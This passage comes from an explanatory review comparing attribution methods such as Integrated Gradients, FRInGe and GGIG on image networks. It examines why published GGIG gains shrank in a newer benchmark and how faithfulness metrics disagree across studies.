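FRInGe-B uses a much simpler pullback metric than FRInGe, yet it beats FRInGe at insertion and deletion on five networks. Separate tuning could explain this, but the result was similar when Martino and Tschiatschek gave both versions the same main settings on 64 photographs. FRInGe-B then scored 0.715 for insertion and FRInGe 0.649. The more detailed geometry therefore did not help to rank pixels, at least with these settings. FRInGe-B was also 11 times as fast, although its completeness error was 48%, compared with 5.5% for FRInGe.

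Martino and Tschiatschek also tested the maps' stability by adding small random changes to 64 photographs. IG's maps changed less than FRInGe's on four of the six networks. On Inception-v3, the median sensitivity was 0.038 for IG and 0.108 for FRInGe.

Smoothing may also help because the test uses the map to restore a blurred photograph. A smooth map restores connected patches, while a speckled one restores isolated dots, which may be of little use to a network even if they are the right pixels. A simple control would be to blur an ordinary IG map and score it again. If the blurred map scored close to FRInGe, most of the benefit would not come from the path.

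### Why GGIG's original scores were so much better

Rahman and colleagues also restored pixels to a blurred photograph, and two of their networks are in the new benchmark. GGIG beat IG by 0.108 to 0.167 on their information curves, but by only 0.011 on Inception-v3 and 0.002 on ResNet-101 in Martino and Tschiatschek's insertion test.

One difference is how the two groups combined results across photographs. Martino and Tschiatschek report the mean probability, while the softmax curve uses the median, which can exaggerate small differences. Suppose partway through the test, the network has recovered its prediction on 55% of the photographs with one map and 45% with another, and its probability is 1 on those photographs and 0 on the rest. The means are 0.55 and 0.45, but the medians are 1 and 0. GGIG's lead was smaller on the accuracy curve, which does not use a median, but still far larger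 than in the new test.

The horizontal axes differ too, since Rahman and colleagues used the entropy of the restored picture instead of the share of pixels restored.

The form of IG could matter even more. Rahman and colleagues left out the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, whereas the new benchmark uses IG as usually defined. Kavak and Wachinger found that multiplying gradients by the input improved scores in other pixel-removal tests. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect. In its overall ranking of eight methods, gradient times input came first (2.32), IG second (2.07) and the vanilla gradient fourth (−0.05). The original GGIG comparison may therefore have used a weakened IG. Picard and colleagues' linear example suggests some caution, because the factor helps most when the test replaces removed pixels with black, and both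 GGIG tests used blur.

Martino and Tschiatschek may have run GGIG with fewer steps than its published settings specify, which could have weakened its results in the new benchmark. At those settings and IG's speed per gradient, GGIG would take about 22 days on one processor to explain 1,001 photographs on all six networks, roughly twice as long as FRInGe. The number of steps barely affected IG, whose insertion score on 64 photographs stayed between 0.651 and 0.653 with 100, 200 and 300 steps, but they report no such check for GGIG.

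The photographs are the last obvious difference. Rahman and colleagues used an unspecified number from ImageNet's test and validation sets.

Nobody has tested which of these explanations is right, though it would not be difficult. A study could run both forms of IG, and GGIG at its published settings, on a few hundred photographs, then compute both kinds of score from the same maps. This would show which change removes GGIG's lead. Until then, the new result deserves more weight on whether GGIG beats IG, because it covers more networks, uses the standard form of IG and comes from researchers who invented neither method.

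### How rankings change with the metric

Larger benchmarks suggest that such clashes are normal. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 attribution methods using 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness. The study used images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three networks for each dataset, and produced about 327,000 attribution maps. It did not include GGIG or Geodesic IG.

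The metrics often disagreed, and the faithfulness metrics disagreed strongly on IG, among other methods. Klein and colleagues also tested whether a method's ranks under different metrics were closer together than random ranks would be. For four methods, including gradient times input, they were clearly closer in only about 27% of cases. A researcher who picks one or two metrics can therefore make such a method look good or bad without being dishonest.

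Klein and colleagues found that Expected Gradients was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness, but in Martino and Tschiatschek's 2026 comparison it was slightly worse than IG at insertion on average. Klein and colleagues also found that adding SmoothGrad to other methods did not substantially improve faithfulness, while SmoothGrad was one of the strongest methods in the 2026 comparison. This second difference is hard to interpret because Martino and Tschiatschek left out the vanilla gradient, so SmoothGrad can't be compared with its unsmoothed version.

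Researchers disagree about whether a ranking of attribution methods carries over to other networks. Klein and colleagues found that it usually does, with some exceptions. Duan and colleagues compared rankings across three networks and three datasets, and found a strong correlation in only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks and 5 of 18 between datasets. Rankings from hiding the most important pixels first never correlated strongly with rankings from hiding the least important first. The rankings were stable only between training stages of the same network.

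Part of this disagreement comes from how strict the comparison is. Duan and colleagues call a rank correlation strong if it is above 0.8. With eight methods, moving one method four places lowers the correlation to 0.76, even if the others keep their order. Klein and colleagues combined many scores before ranking the methods, which reduces the effect of such moves. Both results can be true, and together they suggest that broad tendencies are more reliable than the exact order on one network.

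An earlier study by Tomsett and colleagues found that popular faithfulness metrics correlate weakly. Sarpong and Commey, who summarise it, add that the best method on one metric is often the worst on another, and recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. Martino and Tschiatschek largely did this. GGIG scored better than IG on deletion but worse on magnitude-aligned insertion across all six networks, so publishing only one of these metrics would have hidden the disagreement.
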